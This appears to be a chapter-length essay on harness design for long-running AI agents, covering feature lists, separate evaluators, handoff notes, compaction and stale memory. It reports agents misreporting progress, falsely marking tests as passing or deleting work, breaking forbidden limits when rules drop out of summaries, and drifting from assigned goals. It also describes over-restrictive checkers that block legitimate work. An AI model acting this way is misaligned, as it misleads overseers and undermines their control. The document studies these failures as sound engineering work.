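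*MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for computer simulations in engineering, has a stage called EXCEPTION that is comparable to `needs a person`. Its agents can enter EXCEPTION from any other stage when they fail, and can resume afterwards. Unlike EXCEPTION, `needs a person` also has to cover odd requests made to an agent that is working properly.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) objects that existing designs fix their stages before the work begins and can't change them in response to what the agent finds, and proposes letting the structure grow while the agent works. That makes sense for an agent exploring an unknown environment, but it seems a poor idea for payments, because an agent that can add a stage between `claimed` and `paid` can add a way around approval. The owner should read the cases in `needs a person` every month or so, and if five customers have asked for replacements,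 a developer can add a stage for them.

Strict rules can also block a great deal of legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues tested their checker on a second benchmark, in which attackers try to make the agent misbehave. The agent was allowed to read records but not change them. The checker reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of those tasks required changes. Success stayed the same on the ordinary telecom tasks, which required no changes. The drop resulted from the permissions the experimenters chose, so it shows little about how much legitimate work a checker with suitable permissions would block.

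A guard may also depend on a judgment that code can't make reliably. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent had to recognize from free text whether it was time to act. Code that enforced a model's reading of the text blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct actions. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate was 55%, compared with 63% when it had only the conversation. The refund machine has the same weakness in the condition "the model judges the goods broken". Code can check that a photo has arrived, but the model has to judge whether it shows a crack or a shadow, and recording that judgment in a table doesn't make it more accurate.

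### A task list as many small machines

Each item on a to-do list can be treated as a state machine with two stages, unfinished and finished. The guard is the test the item must pass to be marked finished. A coding agent that builds an application over many runs needs little more than this, because most of its work is easier to undo than a payment.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes such a list. The company's engineers had asked Claude to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Given only a general request, the agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway, and left the next session with half-written features and no explanation. Later in the project, a new session would see that much of the site worked and declare the job done.

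The second failure arises because a code repository contains what earlier sessions built but doesn't show what is still missing. In Huntley's runs, the agent made the opposite mistake and rebuilt existing features it had overlooked. In both cases, the agent had to infer the project's progress from its code.

Anthropic's solution was to list everything the project needed before building any of it. The first session has its own prompt and acts as an *initializer*. It expands the request into a file of more than 200 features, such as starting a new chat with a button. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing it, and a field called `passes`, which starts as `false`. The initializer also writes a script that starts the development server, creates a progress file, and makes a first commit in the version-control system git. The project is finished when every `passes` field is `true`,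 so an agent in a later session can count the remaining features rather than rely on an impression of whether the work is done.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Check the working directory, then read the git history, the progress file and the feature list.
2. Start the server and test that the basic functions still work.
3. Choose the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
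4. Build it and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Change its `passes` field to `true`, commit the code, and add a summary to the progress file.

The test in step 2 catches damage from an earlier session before new code hides it. Working on one feature per session, like the one task per run in Huntley's loop, makes the project slow. *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same two-agent pattern, puts each coding session at 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features take 17 to 50 hours.

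The browser test addresses a third failure. Claude tended to mark features as complete after running small tests on parts of the code, without noticing that the features didn't work for a user. With a tool for controlling a browser, it found bugs that it had missed when reading the code. But it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through that tool, and features that used them had more bugs. The startup script fixed a fourth failure, in which each session wasted time working out how to start the application.

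Small errors in the marks add up. If 1% of the pass marks are wrong, a list of 200 finished features contains two broken ones on average. The chance that all 200 work is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, assuming that the errors are independent. (A session that marks a feature falsely to get out of the work is a case of tampering and needs other defenses.)

The prompt told each session to change only the `passes` fields in the list. Anthropic's current documentation still suggests the wording "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". After some experimenting, the engineers also stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to rewrite it improperly than a Markdown file, which is lightly formatted text. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, notes that the format itself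 does not prevent destructive edits. A session can delete 70 unfinished features and leave a valid JSON file in which every remaining feature is marked as passing.

The rule therefore has the weakest of the three strengths, although the stronger ones would be easy to implement here. The harness can keep a copy of the list, run the session, and compare the two versions, ignoring the `passes` fields. If anything else has changed, it restores the copy. A stricter harness could deny the session write access to the list and let it make changes only through a tool called `mark_passing`, which runs the feature's test before it changes the field.

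Anthropic's post gives no figures for how often agents declared the job finished before or after the list existed, so it is a practitioner's report, not an experiment. The explanation is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a list helps, but their agents often acted against an accurate checklist they had in view.

### Contracts and a separate evaluator

A list written at the start has the same limitation as a table of stages. If the initializer spreads a poor design decision over 200 entries, every later session has to carry it out. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a three-agent successor to the November harness that settles the details later. A *planner* turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification but leaves out technical details, so that an early mistake can't spread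 through the whole project. A *generator* writes the code in sprints, each covering one feature, and an *evaluator* tests the result.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract. The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies in the same file or a new one, for instance by asking for a stricter test, and the exchange continues until both accept. The generator writes code only after that. The contract for one sprint, a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria. Once the code is written, the evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

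In state-machine terms, the contract is a guard that two models write shortly before they need it, and the evaluator decides whether it holds. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A second model is also inclined to be generous, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. This still took several rounds of work, as early versions found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the sprint.

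Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both and asking each for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in the finished game didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness planned 16 features in ten sprints and produced a playable game, though it had rough physics and a wall that blocked the way. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's. AI Engineer reports that the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, so the single agent's run must have cost less than about $10.

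The comparison used one run of each design, and the designs differed in several ways. The planner's specification alone covered much more than the single agent attempted. The evaluator found specific bugs, so it clearly helped, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the contracts. A fairer test would also have spent $200 on single agents, perhaps by running 20 of them and keeping the best result.

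Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. A radical cut failed to match the original quality and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the next attempt removed one part at a time. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and their contracts, because the new model worked coherently for over two hours without having the job divided. The evaluator now tested the application at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. Rajasekaran had already dropped the resets between sessions with Opus 4.5. The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started coding immediately and built fewer features. The agents still shared their state through files on disk.

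The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The game maker cost more, but it was a different task, so it is uncertain whether simplifying the harness saved money. The evaluator was still useful. In its first round it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone, a limit that changes with each new model.

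That method suits a game maker, where a wrong guess about a part wastes an evening and some tokens. The shop can't remove its payment guard for a week to see whether the model still needs it, but it can have the harness log every refused move with the stage, the proposed event and the reason. If a new model goes six months without a refusal, the owner learns that it rarely attempts an illegal payment, and keeping the guard adds no more than a table lookup to each refund.

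## Notes the agent writes for its next run, and how they drift

The shop's harness can log a refused payment on its own, but only the model reads the emails and looks at the photos, so only the model can record that one supplier's lamps tend to crack at the base. Many agents therefore end a run by writing a *handoff note*, free text for the next run about what happened, what the agent learned and what remains to be done.

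Suppose the shop adds one more field to its state file. Every run that calls the model reads this field and writes a new version of it before exiting:

```yaml
notes: >                             # model
  Lamps from the new supplier often crack at the base. Ask for
  a photo of the base before refunding one. Do not refund goods
  that the customer merely dislikes.
```

The harness code computes a field such as `spent_today` by a rule that anyone can read, and the same payments always produce the same total, but the model chooses what goes into `notes`. It chooses at the end of the run, before anybody knows what a later run will need, and the notes don't show what it left out. The text also mixes different kinds of claim. The word "often" may be based on two lamps, the request for a photo is the model's own idea, and the last sentence is the owner's rule. The 10:30 run gets all three sentences,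 stated with equal confidence, without the emails behind them.

Agents tend to act on their notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found an entry in a shopping agent's notes that led it to click "Next" repeatedly instead of buying. The agent succeeded more often after the researchers deleted the entry. They also tried an automatic prompt optimizer on faulty notes, which recovered part of the lost performance by instructing the agent to distrust the notes.

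Notes can still keep a very long job going. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, had a coding agent translate a topology textbook into proofs that a computer can check. Whenever the agent stopped, a script gave it the same short prompt, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. The prompt pointed to a file of rules, including rules to keep numbered files on progress and changes and to consult them when unsure how to continue. The proof checker caught mathematical errors regardless of what the notes contained. But a file can still pass the checker after work is deleted from it, and the agent once discarded 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, with the unclear explanation that it was "reverting to colleague baseline".

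### A fresh start, a summary or a searchable log

A scheduled agent starts each run with only the prompt and whatever the harness adds from the state file. Other agents continue the same conversation until it fills the context window. The harness then usually asks the model to summarize the conversation and continues from the summary, which engineers call *compaction*. Alternatively, the harness keeps every event in a log outside the window, and the agent searches the log when a question comes up.

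| | What the model sees next | When the model selects | Where an omitted detail goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset with notes | The fixed prompt and the note | At the end of the run | Nowhere, unless another file holds it |
| Compaction | A summary of the conversation | When the window is nearly full | Nowhere, unless another file holds it |
| Searchable log | Recent events and search results | When it needs something | It stays in the log, where the agent has to find it |

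Resets and compaction both depend on a text the model writes about its own past. Anthropic's coding harness needed resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model ended work early near its context limit. With Claude Opus 4.5, automatic compaction was enough, but this doesn't show that a summary preserves more than a handoff note does. The refund agent is reset at every run, so it needs good notes even with a model that could work coherently for hours.

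### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects models' performance on long coding and research tasks. They made models compact at points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 at replicating research papers when it compacted earliest and about 0.60 when it compacted later. None of the four alternatives they tried beat a plain summary by the model itself. When a small model wrote the summaries instead, GPT-5.4's score at replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

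The newer models' scores held up partly because the goal never changed and the agent could reread its progress from its own files. Rules that existed only in the conversation were more easily lost. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. The summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model wrote each summary from the previous one, so it couldn't recover a rule once a summary had left it out. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

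The same team also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and that it needs prohibitions only to continue correctly. If they are right, the refund agent's note is most likely to lose the sentence about goods that the customer merely dislikes.

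The effect of a missing rule on an agent's behavior is less obvious. In the rebuilding test, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the effect better. Its agents had a legitimate task and an opportunity to overstep their limits. They never did so with the full original context or with a summary that preserved the limits, so shortening the history did not cause violations by itself. When the summary omitted the limits, the violation rate was 87%.

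Urban ran into the same problem by accident. On December 31 the agent received a special prompt that made one theorem its "singular goal" and didn't mention the file of rules. It began trying tricks that the rules forbade. After a reminder to follow the rules, it finished the proof before the end of the year. A few days later, another special prompt included the reminder from the start, and the problem did not recur.

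### Three systems that keep state outside the context

InfiAgent (Yu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) rebuilds the context at every step from the agent's files and its last ten actions, so the window doesn't fill up however long the task runs. A separate model call reads each long document and returns only the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues gave the agent 80 papers to read, summarize and rate, and counted the papers for which it wrote a summary with at least one statement from the paper's content. To test how much the files contributed, they replaced them with a compressed history in the prompt.

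| Average papers covered, out of 80 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With files | 80.0 | 80.0 | 67.1 |
| With a compressed history instead | 27.7 | 21.1 | 3.2 |

Two commercial coding agents also fell far short of 80 papers. With the same Claude model, Claude Code averaged 29.1, slightly more than the compressed history did, and Cursor averaged 1.0, though such products may stop early to save money. Without files, Claude's best run covered 77 papers and its worst covered 11, so the files mainly made success reliable. The task also suits files unusually well because its 80 items are independent, and a harness with a plain loop could start one run for each paper without skipping any. The count doesn't measure how good the summaries were.

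Scroll, from August, saves every message and tool result in an event log and lets the model search it by writing Python. Search results stay in the program's variables, and the model sees only what its code prints. When old events leave the window, an index of short headlines remains, each with its position in the log. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, compared Scroll with three other designs on LOCA, a test in which an agent uses tools while the data around it grows. All four used the model Qwen3.8-Max. With 256,000 tokens of data, the results were:

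| Design | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Summarizes its history | 65.3% |
| Looks up old history with a recall tool | 66.7% |
| Calls its tools from Python, without Scroll's log | 85.3% |
| Scroll | 86.7% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 75 tasks. If so, Scroll solved one more task than the agent that had only Python. Most of the improvement on this test seems to come from keeping bulky tool results out of the context window, and very little from the log.

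The log matters much more on BEAM, a test with questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens. At that length Scroll scored 73.1, but only 19.9 when summaries replaced the original messages. The summary version scored close to zero on questions that needed exact values. Removing the index of headlines lowered Scroll's score by just 1.8 points. Scroll was weaker on questions that called for an overview. It scored 70.5 at summarizing a long history, against 91.9 for Exabase M-1, a rival system that prepares digests in advance, although the two used different models. Searching also depends on the model's skill, and the same harness with a small Qwen model solved 22.7% of the tasks on LOCA.

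A full log isn't enough on its own. As one alternative, Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and mentioned the file in the summary. This didn't improve results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents in that study already had their progress in files, whereas the BEAM questions depended on details that existed only in the old messages. For the refund agent, a log would help with a question like "what did this customer write in October?" but would add little to the list of paid refunds.

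*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines short notes with links to the evidence behind them. It gives the example of a traveler who books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. B's price drops to $160, but canceling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. An agent whose notes contain only the plan might well switch. In FlowState, the note on the booking links to the cancellation terms, which link to the tool result they came from. The model always sees an index of one-line summaries and opens a full entry when it needs one. It can revise entries from the current request, but not older ones.

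The main baseline for FlowState was the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading its full history. On a customer-service test, FlowState raised the pass rate from 58% to 78% for airline requests and from 74% to 82% for retail ones, and used 41% fewer tokens overall. On MemoryArena, a set of linked tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones, it raised the average success rate by 4.6 percentage points and used 43% fewer tokens. But the agent still failed nearly every complete task in shopping, where success rose from 0% to 5.3%, and in travel planning, where it rose from 0.4% to 0.7%.

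FlowState's ablations support letting the model write its own notes. When the harness assembled the entries by fixed rules at the end of each subtask, success in shopping and travel planning fell to zero. When the agent kept every old entry in full view, it made slightly more partial progress in shopping but used 2.6 times as many tokens. ZipAct, another method in the comparison, keeps one compact state and continually updates it. Its partial progress in shopping was 17.8%, compared with 21.1% for the full history and 42.9% for FlowState.

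### How rewriting wears a note down

The refund agent's `notes` field works more like ZipAct's compact state, because the model writes the whole text again each time. Suppose that a fact in the note survives each rewrite with probability q, independently of the other rewrites. It then survives n rewrites with probability

P(n) = qⁿ

With q = 0.98 and n = 48, qⁿ = 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38. A shop busy enough to call the model in all 48 daily runs would lose 62% of such facts in a day. If only ten runs a day call the model, the same loss takes about five days. Even with q = 0.999, only 24% of the facts survive the 1,440 rewrites of a busy month, although someone comparing two successive versions would rarely notice a difference.

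Notes can lose most of their content in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its whole collection of lessons at every step. At step 60, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no notes. This is a single case, but any method in which a model rewrites everything at once carries the same risk.

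In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much models damage documents over many edits. They collected documents from 52 professional fields and paired every editing task with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content counts as damage. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had damaged an average of 25% of the content. That corresponds to about 98.6% of the content surviving each edit, close to the 98% assumed above.

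But the damage didn't arrive at a steady rate. About 80% of it came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while others left the document nearly perfect. The damage also slowed over time. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 had preserved 72.9% after 20 edits. At a constant rate, it would have preserved about 21% after 100 edits, but it preserved 58.7%. The formula therefore overstates long-term loss and doesn't show how suddenly loss can happen.

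Laban and colleagues also found that the stronger models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it. This matters for notes because a wrong amount is harder to spot than a missing one. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of documents with 1,000 tokens and 60% of those with 10,000, which is a good reason to keep a note short. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help.

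Their tasks were harder than updating a few sentences about lamps, and models are improving fast. In the GPT family, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. A current model would probably damage the refund agent's note much more slowly than these figures suggest.

Notes can also get worse when everything the model reads is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time, and it updated its notes on solving such puzzles after each. With those notes, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

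The fall from 100% may overstate the effect, because the model had already solved those puzzles. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a fairer estimate. Average success was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. In other tests, notes helped at first. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, with full control over its notes, saw its score rise from 40% to 58% and then fall to 48% by step 400. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%.

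The study attributes much of the decline to the models merging lessons from problems that only looked alike and dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the shop, "ask for a photo of the base before refunding a lamp from the new supplier" might become "ask for a photo before refunding a lamp", and then "refund once the photo arrives". Each version looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before, but an agent following the last would refund a working lamp to anyone who sends a picture of it.

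Plausible errors do more harm during a rewrite than obvious ones. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory every night and then answered questions from it. The rewrite lowered its score by 8 points with clean input, by 14 points when the experimenters corrupted 40% of the input with random text, and by 21 points when they used plausible wrong details instead. In one run with each type of corruption, the model wrote 112 notes marking the random text as corrupted but flagged a wrong detail only once. When at least one correct copy of the answer remained beside corrupted ones, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly with random text and 40% with wrong details. So a correct record of the lamp's price may not protect the agent if a wrong price appears next to it.

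### Drift with the goal in plain view

An agent can also drift without losing a word of its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pushed toward a competing goal, such as profit, without ever instructing the agent to switch. Let φ_b be the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when there is no pressure, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is

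GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

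In another version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. Agents drifted further the longer the temporary phase lasted. Arike and colleagues link drift to pattern-matching, a growing tendency to continue whatever the context already contains.

These models date from 2024, and the drift happened inside one conversation. Starting each run with a new context window removes the accumulated pressure, but notes can bring it back. Suppose ten runs in a row each note that a customer was upset about a refusal. The eleventh run starts with its goal intact, but also with ten reminders that pursuing it upsets customers, much like the traders' emails. No experiment described here tests this across separate runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

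### Adding entries instead of rewriting them

The simplest change is to stop the model from editing old notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared several update rules on their puzzles, using GPT-5.4 and the same solutions in the same order for each rule.

| How the notes change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites entries | 43.2% |
| It only adds entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
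| It adds and deletes entries but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| It only adds entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| No notes, only the records of past puzzles | 76.6% |

Deleting entries helped, so keeping every entry unchanged isn't ideal either. Hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones also helped, because early mistakes then couldn't influence later entries. The refund agent could write its notes this way in a separate model call at the end of a run. That call would see only the run's transcript, and the harness would add its answer to the list. These results come from one model and one kind of puzzle, but their order is what one would expect if rewriting causes the harm.

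*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a similar remedy. Each lesson is a separate entry with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list. The method beat several strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. But when Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it and six other memory systems for longer, each one's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting.

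A list that only grows takes more and more tokens to read. If ten runs a day each add 50 words, the notes reach 15,000 words (roughly 20,000 tokens) in a month. Old entries may also contradict newer ones or be out of date. The harness can limit this by showing each run only the entries about its ticket or product. When the model tries to delete an entry, the harness can instead move it to an archive, where the owner can still find it.

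### Keeping the rules out of the notes

The refund agent's example note should not have included one of the owner's rules, because the rule is already in the `goal` field, which the harness copies into every prompt. Other prohibitions belong in that field too. The results from *The Missing Boundary* suggest that keeping prohibitions in every prompt matters more than how the harness shortens everything else. Urban's file of rules applies the idea to a continuing conversation, with an instruction to reread the file whenever the agent resumes from a summary.

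A fixed field protects only what someone has put in it. If the owner mentions a new rule in a chat with the agent, the harness has to save the owner's exact words before the model summarizes them. The traders drifted even though their goal was in the system prompt, so the refund agent could also drift if its notes favor leniency. The guards on payments have to block any improper refunds that the written rules don't prevent.

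### Rewriting into a separate copy

Notes eventually need tidying, and the safest way is to have a model do it while leaving the original untouched. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) announced the company's version, *dreaming*, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganizes an agent's memory. The owner can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

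Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, that reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions, then writes a new store in which duplicates are merged and contradicted entries are replaced with the latest value. The dream never modifies the old store, so an owner who dislikes the new one can discard it. If a dream fails halfway, it leaves a partial new store for inspection. The owner can also supply instructions, such as to preserve certain content unchanged, but requests to alter a particular sentence generally have no effect. Dreaming is still a research preview.

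This design fits the evidence because the model works through many sessions in one job, which did better in the puzzle tests than updating after each session, and can check the notes against the transcripts. But at 48 runs a day, 100 sessions cover only about two days of the refund agent's work, or ten days if the harness leaves out runs that made no model call. Older facts pass from one dream to the next only through the store, so they are still rewritten repeatedly. With one dream a night, if 98% of these facts survive each dream, about 55% would last a month.

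Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value can also introduce errors, because that value may come from a mistaken or dishonest customer. But Anthropic does report a benefit from dreaming. Completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or give the starting rate, though a sixfold rise is possible only from a rate below 17%.

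### Reviewing changes before they take effect

An owner can review notes much more easily when the model only adds to them. Ten new entries a day take a few minutes to read. If the model rewrites all the notes each time, nearly every sentence will show as changed when the owner compares two versions, and the owner will soon stop checking.

Code can catch the crudest failures. After losing the 9,000 lines, Urban added a rule that the agent must compare the size of each new backup with the previous one and explain any decrease in writing. A harness could enforce a similar check by rejecting any note that has shrunk by more than half. That would have stopped the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122, but it would not catch a rewrite that turns "broken" into "disliked", because the length hardly changes.

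Review also takes time, and the next run starts in half an hour. The harness can therefore hold new notes in a queue and give each run the last version that the owner approved. A lesson about cracked lamps then reaches the agent a day late, which is acceptable for the shop. Updates to payments, photos and open requests can't be delayed that long, but the harness writes those fields itself, so they don't wait for review.

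## State that has gone out of date

Reviewing an agent's notes protects them from careless rewriting, but a line can still become wrong when nobody changes it. Suppose the second lamp on order 7731 also arrived broken. A run on Monday moves its $40 refund to `approved`, but the payment provider has locked the shop's account until Thursday for a security check. On Wednesday the customer asks her bank to reverse the charge for that lamp, and she gets her $40 back. When the account reopens on Thursday, the owner still allows refunds on lamps and the day's total is below $200, so the guard lets the payment through and the customer receives a total of $80 for one lamp.

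*Stale state* is a record that was true when written but no longer is. Monday's approval was correct and the file has not changed since, so a format check won't detect the problem. The idempotency key doesn't help either, because the bank didn't use it for the reversal. A workflow that sleeps until Thursday would have the same problem.

### How fast a record goes stale

Suppose a fact changes at random, at a constant average rate r. It then survives a time a without changing with probability exp(−ra), so the chance that a record of age a is wrong is

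P(stale) = 1 − exp(−ra)

If a recorded fact changes once every ten days on average, its rate of change r is 0.1 per day, and a three-day-old record is wrong with probability 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. After half an hour the chance is 0.2%, and after two weeks it is 75%. Most actions depend on several facts. If an action depends on five independent facts that change at this rate, and each record is three days old, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%.

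The constant rate is a crude assumption. A customer is more likely to go to the bank on the third day of waiting than on the first, and a supplier's contract ends on a date known in advance. A fact can also change back, which makes the old record right again. The formula is good enough for choosing rough limits, but not for predicting what happens to one refund.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use the same model and split the age of the evidence into two parts. If someone last verified the evidence at time t_v, the agent decides at t_d and acts at t_a, then

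t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

Better information on Monday can remove the gap before the decision, but not the three days between the decision and the payment. With r = 0.1, a fact behind the approval has at most a 74% chance of still being true on Thursday, however carefully the agent checked it on Monday. Only information that arrives after Monday can raise that chance.

The researchers tested this idea by giving models invented decisions followed by a stream of invented news. In one case, an assistant picks a restaurant at 1:05 p.m. for dinner at 8:30, and at 6:40 the grid operator announces a power cut at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. Models that received no later news were right in exactly the share of cases where the original choice still held, 36% in one set and 50% in another. When models received the decisive notice, they changed their choice 91%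 to 100% of the time.

Matching the notice to the decision was harder. In the set with the restaurant, a keyword search using the decision's text found 62% of the decisive notices. The search found 92% when a model had listed, at the time of the decision, the events that would invalidate it. With each approval, the refund agent could save a similar list of events, such as a bank reversal, a replacement lamp or a withdrawn complaint.

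### Changes that nobody announces

Sometimes the only sign of a change is a remark in a message about something else. On Wednesday the lamp's buyer might ask about bulbs without mentioning the refund: "My bank has sorted it out, thanks. Which bulbs fit the other lamp?"

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice such changes. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios, which experts checked, set in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In each, a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. One user says that he cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Every scenario comes with three tests:

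- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike, since the user rides it every day.
- An open request, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The nine language models scored between 2.6% and 55.2% overall. The table shows four of these models, along with the best of five existing memory systems and CUPMem, the researchers' prototype.

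| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68.0% |

The false-premise column is the most worrying one for an agent with a state file. Gemini usually identified an old fact as outdated when asked about it, but relied on that fact when a request assumed it was still true. A prompt such as "this refund is approved, send the payment" similarly assumes that Monday's facts still hold.

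LightMem often failed even when it found the newer remark. For open requests, it retrieved the remark in 68% of cases, but 79% of those answers failed. When the newer remark first arrived, LightMem retrieved the matching old entry 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory.

When a new remark arrives, CUPMem has a model compare it with the old entries it might affect, including entries on other subjects. The model decides whether to keep, replace or retire each entry, or mark it as unknown. Later answers can use only active entries. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on the direct questions and false premises. On open requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini without a memory system, though Gemini is a much stronger model.

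*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) investigates the cause of these remaining failures. A common way to check an answer is to extract its claims and compare each with the record, but this misses an answer that depends on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas in Seattle doesn't contain the claim "the user lives in Seattle". When GPT-5.5 checked answers this way, it caught the outdated assumption for 88% of the direct questions but only 38% of the open requests.

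Their tool, StateAuditor, therefore starts from the record, listing the facts that have changed and checking whether the draft answer fits each current value. A model proposes each change, quoting the old and new values. Code checks that both quotations exist in memory and that the new one is more recent, and a model then repairs the answer. StateAuditor scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version and 39.5% for the same answers with no audit. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

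The tool rewrote about 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding unnecessary questions. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and scored 72.3%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, neither the new tool nor a variant with an extra check significantly improved accuracy. The code also can't determine whether the newer statement replaces the older one. It accepted all 290 test cases in which the quotations and dates were valid but the new fact did not replace the old one.

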